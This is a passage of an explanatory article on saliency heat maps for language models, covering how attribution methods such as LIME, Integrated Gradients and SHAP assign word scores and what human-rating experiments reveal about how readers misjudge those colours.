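# Judging Saliency Explanations of Language Models: Human Studies, Automatic Tests and Why They Disagree

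## What a saliency explanation is and what it can be judged by

A saliency explanation, also called a feature attribution, is a set of scores that indicate how much each word of a text mattered to a language model's output. People mostly see it as a heat map, with stronger colour behind the words that have higher scores. A person may have to act on a model's output, such as a verdict that a review is positive, but nobody can tell the reasons for that verdict from the model's many numerical parameters. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a content moderator who must rule on an appeal against the automatic removal of a post. Without an explanation, the moderator has to go through the whole post to find out why the model flagged it, whereas a heat map could point to the relevant passage.

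Saliency explanations caught on early in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers from the field's main conferences of the preceding seven years. In 29 of them, the explanation consisted of importance scores for features such as words, and all 29 displayed the scores as saliency. Researchers were much slower to agree on what makes such an explanation good, partly because "good" can mean at least five different things here.

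### From scores to colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, define the object in a way that covers nearly every version of it. Take a model $f$ and a text of $n$ words. An explanation method $E_f$ is a function that assigns one number to each word:

$$E_f : (w_1, \dots, w_n) \mapsto (s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

A higher $s_i$ means that word $i$ mattered more. "Word" here also covers punctuation marks, which get their own scores, and the pieces into which some models split long words. The sentence "Great service, thanks Don." therefore has six scores: four for the words, one for the comma and one for the full stop.

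Danilevsky and colleagues treat calculating the scores and displaying them as separate jobs, the first for AI scientists and engineers and the second, ideally, for specialists in user experience. Schuff and colleagues showed each score, a number between 0 and 1, as the saturation of a red background, so that 0 is white, 0.25 pale pink and 1 full red. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, coloured words with positive scores red, words with negative scores blue and the rest grey. With a single colour, a reader cannot tell whether a word counts for or against the model's prediction, and with any colour scheme it is hard to work out the score from the shade.

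### How the methods arrive at their scores

A model computes attention weights as part of producing its output. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced them for a translation system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). The network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its hidden state. It then gives each hidden state a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted sum of the hidden states to the layers that produce the output. A high weight means the word's hidden state made up a large share of that sum.

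That claim is weaker than it sounds, because the hidden state at the position of "Don" already contains information about the rest of the sentence. In a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries a memory along, a word can also affect the output through the memory, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, and the attention weights do not reflect this. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show that different attention weights can produce the same output. Their network gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale, with a high attention weight on "waste". They then constructed a different set of weights that favoured "was", left everything else in the model alone, and got 0.01 again. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compute attention in many layers, so someone also has to decide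 how to merge the weights into one score per word before colouring the text.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, never looks inside the model. It deletes random selections of words from the text, runs the model on each shortened version and records the outputs. Then it fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

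$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a shortened text, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for the words present and absent, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the original text. The fitted weights are the scores. Importance here is a word's estimated effect across many mutilated versions of the text, most of which no one would ever write, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no faithful linear formula may exist if the model behaves too irregularly around the text in question.

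Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a baseline that represents the absence of information. A network encodes each word as a list of numbers, and for text the recommended baseline sets all of these to zero. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, typically in 20 to 300 steps. At each step it measures the gradient, meaning how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each number, and it accumulates the results:

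$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A word's score is the sum of the values for all the numbers that encode it. The scores of all the words in a text add up exactly to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, so each score is a share of that difference. A different baseline would give different shares. The all-zero baseline is not a valid text. The practical argument for using it is that training tends to leave unimportant words with small numbers, so zero is a sensible limit.

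DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference that the user chooses, and its scores also sum to the change in output, but it takes one large step instead of many small ones. It records how far each unit of the network departs from its value on the reference, then passes these differences back from the output to the words in one pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, mainly wanted to deal with saturation. Suppose that "Great" and "thanks" are each sufficient for a fully positive verdict. Deleting either one changes nothing, and the gradient at the input is also zero, so a method that relies on single deletions or on that one gradient would score both words as irrelevant, while DeepLIFT gives them credit. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute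 the same function, while Shrikumar and colleagues maintain that Integrated Gradients can still produce highly misleading results.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the players. The version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* starts from the output to expect when no word is known. It reveals the words one at a time and notes how far each one moves the expected output. The order of revealing makes a difference, so the score of a word is its average over all possible orders:

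$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of words and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the words in $S$ are known. Six words can be ordered in 720 ways, and a long review has far too many orders to try, so people use approximations. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights, and Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores sum to the output, absent words get zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are known.

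Showing that only one method meets three conditions does not settle what importance should mean. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole straight line from the baseline, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output. Shapley values assign one half to each input, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is changed from zero to its actual value, and each input comes second in half of the orders. Simple deletion would assign 1 to each, since setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero.

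None of these answers is mistaken. The model has only one operation and is completely known, but the scores still differ because the methods measure different things about it. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own result to the Shapley result is "somewhat subjective". A reader cannot tell from the colours alone what a method measured.

### Five criteria and one full stop

The sentence "Great service, thanks Don." appears in the rating screen that Schuff and colleagues built for their experiments. The rest of this example is hypothetical. A sentiment model has learned from reviews in which satisfied customers nearly always ended with a full stop and angry ones hardly ever did. It rates this sentence 97% positive. In the heat map, the full stop is deep red (0.85), "Great" is pale pink (0.30), "thanks" is paler (0.20), and the other words are almost white. Deleting the full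 stop lowers the model's rating to 40% and changes its verdict to negative.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. The invented map is faithful at least about the full stop, because the verdict does depend on it. Something similar has happened with a real classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but when they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

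**Plausibility** is how well an explanation matches what people would consider good reasons for the output. The map fails here because almost anyone would mark "Great" and "thanks". A map that marked those words would look better but would be wrong for this model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took the terms plausibility and faithfulness from earlier work and argued for keeping them strictly apart, after finding that many papers confused them or didn't say which one they were testing. Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than any other combination. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation can never be evidence of its faithfulness,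 since anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers still disagree about whether plausibility is worth measuring.

Faithfulness is the harder of the two to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only tests that rest on three assumptions, often unstated. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which heat maps need, is that some parts of a text matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The third assumption fails even for the $\min$ function of two inputs. Since every explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness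 for particular models, tasks or kinds of input than give a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

Both criteria leave out how a person reads the map. **Comprehension** is how closely the importance a reader perceives matches the importance the explanation displays. Schuff and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important they thought a given word had been to the model. They kept this question separate from faithfulness because a reader can misread an accurate map. One participant, asked to rate the full stop after "Room was amazing", could not see why it should matter and wrote: "I choose a 3, even though the AI coded it as red color." A reader who discounts the colour on Don's full stop in the same way will form a false belief about the model from a faithful map. Experiments have found that trivial features such as word length also shift these ratings.

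**Simulatability** is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the basic procedure, forward simulation, to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). People see the input and the explanation, but have no access to the model, and guess its decision. This is too easy for Don's review, because everyone would guess "positive" even without the colours, so a correct guess is no evidence that the heat map helped. A better test is to ask what the model will do once the full stop is removed, but a reader who understands the map can still fail it. They can't tell from a score of 0.85 whether the rating will drop to 60% or to 40%, and only a drop to 40% flips the verdict. The score can also be misleading. In the $\min$ example, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ an importance of zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that removing $x_2$ would be harmless,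 when the output would fall from 1 to 0.

**Usefulness** is how much an explanation improves a person's performance at a task, such as catching the model's errors. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system whose heat maps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the maps would not show how the model reached any of its outputs. The example is extreme, since a system that could detect its own errors could correct them. But any correlation between how sensible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whatever the model relied on.

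The red full stop can help one person and hurt another. An employee who sorts reviews and has to accept or reject each verdict may see it, decide that the model is broken, and reject a correct verdict. A developer who sees the same map may try "Terrible service, thanks Don.", get another positive rating, and discover what is wrong with the training data. The implausible map helps the developer, provided that it is faithful. The employee might have done better with a map that marked "Great", or with no map. So anyone who calls one explanation method better than another has to say which of the five criteria a good explanation must satisfy, and for whom.

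## How readers rate word importance in a heat map

A heat map informs readers only if they perceive roughly the importance it displays. Much of the research on explaining language models assumes that they do, because deeper red means more important and anyone can see which of two words is redder. Schuff and colleagues tested this assumption in three experiments, in which 135 people gave 20,250 ratings of how important single words had been to a model. The ratings followed the colours closely, but they also depended on word length, and often on sentence length or how many sentences the person had already rated, none of which has anything to do with the displayed score.

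### An experiment without right answers

In the English experiment, 50 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read the same 150 sentences from customer reviews in a different order. The heat maps supposedly explained a sentiment model. For each sentence, the participant rated one randomly chosen word from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important) and could leave a comment. This produced 7,500 ratings.

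Schuff and colleagues asked about only one word per sentence because a rating for one word could have influenced the next. They used a fixed-width font so that the coloured area behind a word was exactly proportional to its number of letters. They left out a practice round to see whether ratings change with experience. In the later part of the session, they included three trap sentences to detect people who had stopped paying attention. One worker failed all three and was replaced. Before the analysis, the researchers dropped 8 ratings of words with 20 or more characters and 50 ratings that had taken a minute or longer, which left 7,442.

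The researchers drew the scores behind the colours at random rather than taking them from a sentiment model. They drew new scores for each participant, so "amazing" could be white for one person and deep red for the next. A real model would nearly always make "amazing" dark and "the" pale, and if people then gave "amazing" a 7, nobody could tell whether they had read the colour or judged the word. Random scores break the link between colour and word, and they cover the range from white to full red evenly. Schuff and colleagues also argue that maps which make no sense are worth testing in their own right, because a model's reasoning may make no sense either.

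The researchers did not decide in advance which rating each colour deserves. A score of 0.5 lies halfway between white and full red, but that doesn't make 4 the correct rating. Someone who saves 7 for extreme cases and someone who gives 7s freely may both have understood the map. So the researchers tested whether people rate the *same* colour differently because of something else, such as word length. If two words both have a score of 0.5 and the longer one systematically gets the higher rating, then length has affected how people read the map. This method can reveal inconsistency, but not whether people see too little importance in short words or too much in long ones.

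### Separating the colour from everything else

To pull the influences apart, Schuff and colleagues fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model to the ratings. The name is forbidding, but it is an ordinary linear regression with a few additions. Suppose that the rating $y$ depends only on the displayed score $s$ and the word's length $\ell$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \ell + \varepsilon$$

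Here $\beta_2$ is how many points the rating rises with each extra letter when the colour stays the same, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If word length doesn't affect the rating, $\beta_2$ is zero.

This version treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 150 of them and some people rate everything high. A *mixed* model therefore adds terms for each participant $p$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \ell + b_p + c_p s + \varepsilon$$

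The term $b_p$ measures how generously this person rates words in general, and $c_p$ measures how much more steeply than average their ratings rise as the colour deepens. Statisticians call these terms random effects because the regression treats the participants as a sample from a larger population. The researchers added the same pair of terms for each sentence, in case some sentences get higher ratings than others.

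Straight lines are also too rigid, since a fifth letter may matter more than a fifteenth. An *additive* model replaces $\beta_2 \ell$ with a smooth curve $f(\ell)$ fitted to the data. The fitting procedure penalises bends, so the curve stays straight, or even flat, unless a more complicated shape fits the ratings sufficiently better. The curve's effective degrees of freedom measure its complexity. A value of about 1 means a nearly straight line, and a value close to 0 means that the procedure has almost removed the factor. In the English experiment, the value was 2.54 for word length and 0.0005 for a word's position in its sentence. The researchers also included a surface for every pair of numerical factors, in case the effect of one depends on the other. For factors without a numerical scale, such as capitalisation, the regression estimates one number per category.

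What remains is that a rating is an ordered category. Nobody knows that the step from 6 to 7 is as large in a participant's mind as the step from 3 to 4. The *ordinal* model therefore assumes a continuous, unobserved ("latent") sense of importance $y^*$ and predicts that:

$$y^* = f_1(s) + f_2(\ell) + \dots + f_{12}(s, \ell) + \dots + b_p + c_p s + \varepsilon$$

Six cut points divide the latent scale into the seven ratings. In the English experiment they are −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. A latent value below −1 becomes a rating of 1, a value between −1 and 1.31 becomes a 2, and so on up to 7 for values above 9.22. For example, a participant gives a word with a latent value of 3.2 a rating of 3, because 3.2 is just under 3.29. If a slightly longer word with the same colour seems a little more important, raising the value to 3.4, the rating becomes 4. An equal increase from 4.0 to 4.2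 would leave the rating at 4.

Because of the noise, the average latent value and the cut points determine only how likely each rating is. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, as is usual in such models, an average latent value of 3.2 gives a 48% chance of a rating of 4 or higher, and 3.4 gives 53%. A small distortion therefore changes the chance of a given rating only slightly, and it takes many ratings to detect.

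### Which factors shifted the ratings

The other two experiments used the same question and nearly the same regression. In the German one, 25 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland rated words in 150 sentences, which were longer than the English ones, for a total of 3,750 ratings. The colours were again random, but the supposed model was now a fact-checker.

In the third experiment, 60 new participants each rated another 150 English review sentences. This time the colours showed Integrated Gradients scores for a real sentiment classifier, computed in 30 steps from the baseline to the input. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each of three displays, so 3,000 of the 9,000 ratings are for the ordinary heat map. The results below cover only those 3,000 ratings.

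In the table, F compares the estimated effect of a factor with its uncertainty, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor made no difference. "No" means that p was above the usual threshold of 0.05. A score's rank is its place among the scores in the same sentence, and a word's sentiment is its dictionary value, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
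|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | F = 728.9, p < 0.0001 | F = 148.1, p < 0.0001 | F = 283.3, p < 0.0001 |
| Word length | F = 4.2, p < 0.0001 | F = 3.9, p < 0.0001 | F = 4.2, p < 0.0001 |
| Sentence length | F = 1.8, p = 0.0001 | F = 1.8, p = 0.0003 | No (p = 0.23) |
| Place in the session | F = 2.1, p = 0.0001 | F = 2.5, p < 0.0001 | No (p = 0.26) |
| Rank of the score | F = 4.4, p < 0.0001 | No (p = 0.70) | F = 2.1, p = 0.0002 |
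| Sentiment of the word | F = 1.6, p = 0.0065 | Not tested | No (p = 0.06) |
| Place in the sentence | No (p = 0.79) | F = 2.8, p = 0.0002 | No (p = 0.98) |
| Capitalisation | No (p = 0.16) | F = 7.6, p = 0.0005 | No (p = 0.43) |
| Grammatical role | No (p = 0.24) | F = 2.6, p < 0.0001 | No (p = 0.34) |
| Word frequency | No (p = 0.11) | No (p = 0.28) | F = 2.3, p < 0.0001 |

The displayed score affects readers' ratings much more than any other factor in every experiment. In the English experiment with random scores, its F value is about 729, against about 4 for word length. Readers gave higher ratings to words in more saturated red, with a slight irregularity only for scores near 1. Word length is the only other factor that reached significance in all three experiments.

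Importance ratings for English words rise with word length up to about eight letters and then fall, a drop that has no settled explanation. The German ratings level off at around fifteen letters, perhaps because German words are longer and German forms long compounds. In the English data, length also interacts with other factors, most strongly with how common the word is (F = 6.6, higher than for length alone). The English curve is therefore an average, and length seems to affect different words rather differently.

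Readers rate a word as less important in longer sentences. They also rate it lower when other words in the sentence have darker colours, even if its own colour stays the same. A word with a score of 0.5 therefore looks more important among pale words than among dark ones. This effect of rank did not appear in the German data.

Readers gave higher importance ratings as a session went on. In English the ratings rose almost linearly and were still rising at the 150th sentence, whereas in German they stopped rising about halfway through. The German sentences contained more words, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that seeing more coloured words per sentence helped those participants settle into the scale sooner.

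Among words of the same colour, readers rated those with strong sentiment, positive or negative, as more important than neutral ones. They gave the lowest ratings to slightly positive words.

In German, words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 units higher on the latent scale than words in lower case, with a standard error of 0.96, so the true difference could be near zero or close to 4. Words with an initial capital scored 0.41 higher, a much more precise estimate. But German capitalises all nouns, so readers could have produced this result by considering nouns more informative, even if capitals had no effect on them.

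### Three suspected causes

Schuff and colleagues chose the factors with three sources of bias in mind, one of which is visual perception. A long word has a larger red area behind it, so it may look more important than a short word in the same shade. The effects of sentence length and rank could also be visual, since people judge colours against other colours. In a long sentence with many shades, a reader may hesitate to call any of them the maximum. Several participants' comments fit this account. One counted four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!", saw that "Absolutely" was the third darkest, and gave it a 3. Another rated a pale pink "Best" as a 2 because other words in the sentence were darker.

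When words are very pale, some participants also seem to judge only whether there is any colour, although the underlying scores differ only by degree. One participant saw no colour behind a punctuation mark and gave it a 1. Another rated a faintly coloured surname and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

The second suspected source is belief, together with anthropomorphism, the habit of treating the model as a mind like one's own. When asked what mattered to the model, people may instead answer the easier question of what would have mattered to them, which psychologists call attribute substitution. The higher ratings for emotive words are consistent with this, since people would use those words themselves to judge a review. The effects of grammatical role in the German experiment are also consistent with it. Expressions of time such as "today" scored 1.70 units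 higher than punctuation marks of the same colour, and numbers scored 1.39 higher. A person checking facts would look at dates and numbers first. These roles matter less for judging a review, which may be why grammar had no detectable effect in English.

The comments on belief are less clear-cut. The participant who gave a red full stop only a 3, because it could not be important, relied on their own belief. Another saw a review consisting of the single word "best" in a light colour and wrote that a lone word ought to be important, but rated it 2 because of the colour. In the German experiment, Schuff and colleagues found numerous comments in which participants mixed their own estimate of a word's importance with the importance shown. One reason may be that a heat map shows no reasoning, so readers supply their own. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study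 of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants disliked highlighted words, mainly because the highlighting had no explicit connection to the underlying reasoning.

The third source is learning, which would explain why ratings rose during a session. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people begin cautiously, to leave room at the top of the scale for more extreme cases, and become bolder once they know what the maps look like. The word "learning" may overstate this, because there is no correct rating to show whether the later ratings were better or just higher.

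The experiments show that the factors shift the ratings, but why each one does so is mostly a matter of interpretation. For example, longer words may be rated as more important because their red area is larger, or because the shortest items in a review are punctuation marks and words like "I" and "a", which people may consider unimportant whatever their area. The regression takes grammatical role and word frequency into account, which weakens the second explanation without ruling it out. The first is better supported, because the effect of length disappeared when the researchers replaced the colours with bars of equal width.

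### How much a distortion matters

An F value measures how strong the evidence for an effect is, and with thousands of ratings that evidence can be very strong even when the effect is tiny. The size of the distortions can be judged on the latent scale, where Schuff (2024) plots the estimated curves in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis that describes the experiments again. In the English experiment with random scores, the curve for the displayed score rises by roughly 10 units from white to full red. The curves for word length, sentence length, place in the session, rank and sentiment each change by about one unit or less.

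The English cut points are about 2 units apart, so a shift of 0.8 units, which is close to the effect word length can have, raises the average rating by about 0.4 points, for instance from 4.5 to 4.9. Making the colour darker by less than a tenth of the scale would have about the same effect, which is of little concern for one word in one map.

When several factors push in the same direction, their effects add up. Suppose a full stop in a ten-word sentence near the start of the session has exactly the same colour as an eight-letter emotive word in a three-word sentence near the end. Going by the curves, readers will rate the emotive word more than one point higher. Most of these factors lower the rating of the full stop in Don's review. The German effects may be larger, since the plotted range for word length runs from 2.5 to 5 and some ratings span only 1.3 units there. But that range includes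 the margin of error, which is wide with 25 people.

Some of the effects are also less certain than their p values suggest. The regression gives each participant their own slope for colour but assumes that word length, sentiment and the other factors influence everyone equally. If their influence varies, the analysis overstates the evidence for these effects, because 7,442 ratings from 50 people contain less information about people in general than the same number from 7,442 people. Schuff and colleagues suspect that belief varies a lot from person to person.

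The number of tests is another reason for caution. Schuff explains in the thesis that every additional test is another chance of a false positive, and lists several corrections. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten factors. The effects of word length, sentence length, rank and place in the session remain clearly significant at that threshold. The effect of sentiment, with a p-value of 0.0065, does not, although it would survive the less strict Holm procedure. Since the German experiment didn't test sentiment and the Integrated Gradients experiment found no significant effect of it, the statistical case for belief bias in sentiment ratings rests on one borderline result and is much weaker than the case for word length.

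Crowdworkers may not be typical readers either. They had never used the supposed model, faced no consequences for misjudging it and had only seconds for each map. A developer who has already seen a model rely on full stops might believe a map that colours one red. The participants also differed a great deal in how high they rated words overall and in how strongly they responded to colour, so an average may describe few of them well. Which sentence they were rating made almost no difference by comparison.

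The type of text can matter too. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which deals with medical documents, reports that how helpful people found highlighted words depended on the combination of article type and highlighting method. The study measured perceived helpfulness rather than importance, but its result is a reason not to assume that findings from restaurant reviews apply to other texts. Schuff and colleagues ask researchers to repeat their experiments with the intended audience and task.

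### Misreading a colour or disagreeing with it

The participant who marked down the red full stop had read the colour correctly but doubted that a full stop could have been important. Participants were asked how important they *think* the word was to the model, so someone who thinks the explanation is wrong can give a rating that differs from the colour.

Such doubts can be reasonable. A sensible reader would estimate a word's importance by combining what they expect with what the map shows, giving the map more weight the more they trust it. Complete trust would be a mistake, since explanation methods can give different results even for a function as simple as the smaller of two numbers. In the experiments with random scores, the participants who distrusted the colours were right, because the colours contained no information about any model.

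Discounting a random map is harmless because the map contains no information about the model. But a reader who discounts a faithful map, such as the one of Don's review, misses what the model relied on. Because the experiment used random scores, the ratings show that people's expectations influence their answers, but they can't show that people would be better off without those expectations.

This defence works for sentiment and for dates and numbers in fact checking, where people have reason to expect a competent model to look at certain words. It partly works for rank. Integrated Gradients divides a fixed total among the words, so comparing a word with its neighbours is a reasonable way to read the map, and calling it a bias seems harsh. A similar argument could excuse lower ratings in longer sentences, where the total is divided among more words.

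The effects of sentence order and word length on readers' ratings are the clearest cases of people taking something from a heat map that its scores do not contain. No theory about sentiment models implies that the same shade of red means more in the 140th sentence of a session than in the 10th. Nor are two extra letters in an adjective a reason to think that a model relied on it more, at least once grammar and word frequency are accounted for.

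The evidence that people discount full stops as a class is weaker than the comment suggests. Grammatical role, which includes punctuation, had no significant effect on the English ratings. In German, people rated dates and numbers above punctuation marks of the same colour, but they rated articles and prepositions about the same as punctuation. Full stops get lower ratings in English mainly because they are short and have no sentiment. To find out how often people deliberately overrule a colour, an experimenter would have to ask participants separately how important the map shows a word to be and how important they believe it was.

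### What changes with real scores

Two irrelevant cues, word length and rank, affected people's ratings even when the heat maps were not random. In the experiment with Integrated Gradients, the colours came from a common explanation method applied to a working classifier, yet word length had almost the same F value as before and rank was significant again. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later reported effects of word length, capitalisation, grammatical role and place in the session for SHAP scores as well.

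The effects that did not reappear with Integrated Gradients are harder to interpret. The ordinary heat map received 3,000 ratings, compared with 7,442 in the English experiment with random scores, so a small effect could more easily go unnoticed. Changes over time were also hard to detect. All participants saw the sentences in the same order, so high ratings for the 20th sentence could reflect either its place in the session or the sentence itself. The earlier English experiment separated the two by giving each person a different order. Participants also switched between displays after every 50 sentences, so nobody had a long uninterrupted run with the heat map.

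Real scores, unlike random ones, make it hard to separate the effect of colour from the reader's own judgement. A sentiment classifier is likely to rely on emotive words, so these words will tend to have dark colours, and a high rating for "amazing" could come from either the colour or the reader's judgement. The lack of a significant effect of sentiment (p = 0.06) is therefore weak evidence that belief plays no part when the scores are real. The effect of word frequency, which appeared only in this experiment, is also hard to interpret. It could be a habit of readers that the other experiments missed, or a by-product of the way real scores vary between common and rare words.

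Using a real method also doesn't show whether the participants understood the classifier. Schuff and colleagues did not check how faithfully the Integrated Gradients scores reflected the classifier, and the participants never had to predict its outputs or find its mistakes. If one word gets a 5 and an equally red word gets a 4, that is evidence that people read the colors unevenly, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the difference would change what a person does.

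## How neighbouring words and the display change what readers perceive

Readers do not take in a heat map one word at a time, as the effect of a score's rank in the English experiments suggested. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a later paper by the same five researchers, looks at the words directly to the left and right of the rated word. The researchers had already tried to remove some distortions by changing the display, first by adjusting the colours and then by replacing them with bars.

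### What "New" does to "York"

An explanation method scores "New" and "York" separately, but readers take them together as the name of one city. To test whether the colour of "New" affects how important "York" seems, the researchers took 150 sentences from Wikipedia, which is full of names and set phrases. They kept the same rating task and told participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence was fact or non-fact.

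The first experiment used random scores, and 64 of the 76 people recruited passed the attention checks. In the second, 36 people saw SHAP scores for a version of BART, a language model from Facebook. The highest score was only 0.405, so the researchers divided all the scores by 0.405 to use the full range of colour.

They also needed a rule for telling "New York" apart from "York since". They called two neighbouring words a chunk if the words belonged directly together in the sentence's grammatical structure and their statistical association was in the top eighth. They required both because statistics alone would let in "is an" and "footballer who", which occur together far more often than expected by chance, and grammar alone would let in loose pairs such as "the city". They then extended the regression so that a rating could depend on how much darker or paler each neighbour was, with separate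 estimates for left and right neighbours and for chunks and other pairs.

Suppose "York" is mid-red in a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO". According to the estimates for random scores, a darker "New" makes people rate "York" as more important, moving the rating towards the neighbour's colour (assimilation). A darker "since" makes them rate "York" as less important (contrast). Unrelated words on either side produced contrast. Only the left-hand word of a chunk such as "New York" produced assimilation, and only when the rated word's score was between about 0.25 and 0.75. The colour of "York" had no detectable effect on the rating of "New" (p = 0.58), possibly because English readers reach "New" first.

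The evidence for these effects is uneven. Contrast from unrelated left neighbours is the best supported (p = 0.002). Assimilation within a chunk (p = 0.038) and contrast from the right (p = 0.049) would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four neighbour effects tested. With a different measure of word association, the p-value for assimilation rose to 0.08. The researchers also chose their definition of a chunk partly because it fitted the ratings at least as well as any alternative, which tends to make the result look stronger. But the patterns looked similar under all the definitions they tried, and direct comparisons between left and right neighbours, and between chunks and other pairs, also showed significant differences.

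With SHAP scores, the asymmetry reversed. Left neighbours had no significant effect, whether in a chunk (p = 0.49) or not (p = 0.37), but the right-hand word of a chunk did (p = 0.01). So "York" affected the rating of "New", which moved towards the colour of "York" if "New" was pale and away from it if "New" was mid-red. The researchers reasonably take this as confirmation that left and right differ, but the effect came from opposite sides in the two experiments. They suspect the reason is that SHAP scores depend on one another. Unlike random scores, SHAP scores do not cover all combinations of colours evenly. The SHAP experiment was also smaller, and even the displayed score had an F value of only 19, against 581 with random scores.

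Assimilation and contrast are terms from psychology for a judgement shifting towards or away from something a person has just seen. Förster and colleagues (2008) linked assimilation to looking at a whole and contrast to looking at details. People may therefore see "New York" as a whole but compare "York" and "since" as separate items. However, the experiments did not vary how people looked at the text, and this explanation does not obviously predict that "York" would have opposite effects on a pale and a mid-red "New". The contrast effects may have a simpler cause, since any shade of red looks paler next to a darker one.

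### What replicated

The first experiment with Wikipedia sentences also tested whether the earlier results held. With random scores, word length and place in the session again had clear effects, as did grammatical role (p < 0.0001 for all three). Capitalisation had a weaker effect (p = 0.04). Sentence length (p = 0.43) and the rank of the score (p = 0.12) had no clear effect.

In the earlier experiments, grammatical role and capitalisation mattered in German but not in English, and it was unclear whether the language or the task was responsible. Both effects have now appeared in English, so German noun capitals can't be the whole explanation. The German experiment and the new English one both involve fact checking and use texts that are less chatty than reviews. Rank may have lost its effect because the new regression already includes the neighbours' colours, which are part of what rank measures.

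The paper reports that the same four effects appeared with SHAP scores. Its detailed results support this for word length and place in the session, but for capitalisation they seem to give p = 0.71, with the numbers shifted by one column. The entry for grammatical role has an F value of 8,468, compared with 2.9 in the random-score experiment. It also has 36 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of participants, and looks like a misplaced figure for differences between participants. Rank was significant with SHAP scores (p = 0.002), as it had been with Integrated Gradients.

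If people read phrases as units, single words may be the wrong thing to colour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two alternatives. One scores pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) by how much their interaction contributes to the output. The other scores pairs of longer passages from different parts of the input. One way to find these passages is to treat the tokens as a network, with their interactions as links, and look for closely connected groups. With one score for a whole passage, readers would not have to combine the scores for "New" and "York" themselves. But that score would hide any difference between the two words. If a model reacted to "New" the same way in "New York" and "New Zealand", readers could see this fault only from separate scores.

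### Correcting the colours

Schuff and colleagues' first remedy keeps the heat map but changes its colours. If readers see too little importance in short words, the display can make those words redder. It is hard to know how much redder, because no colour has a correct importance rating.

Their solution is to compare each word with a fixed reference. The regression from the English experiment with random scores can predict how important a word will seem, on the latent scale, from its score $s$ and its context $x$, which includes its length, its sentiment, the length of the sentence and so on. Call this prediction $u(s, x)$. The procedure uses it twice for each word:

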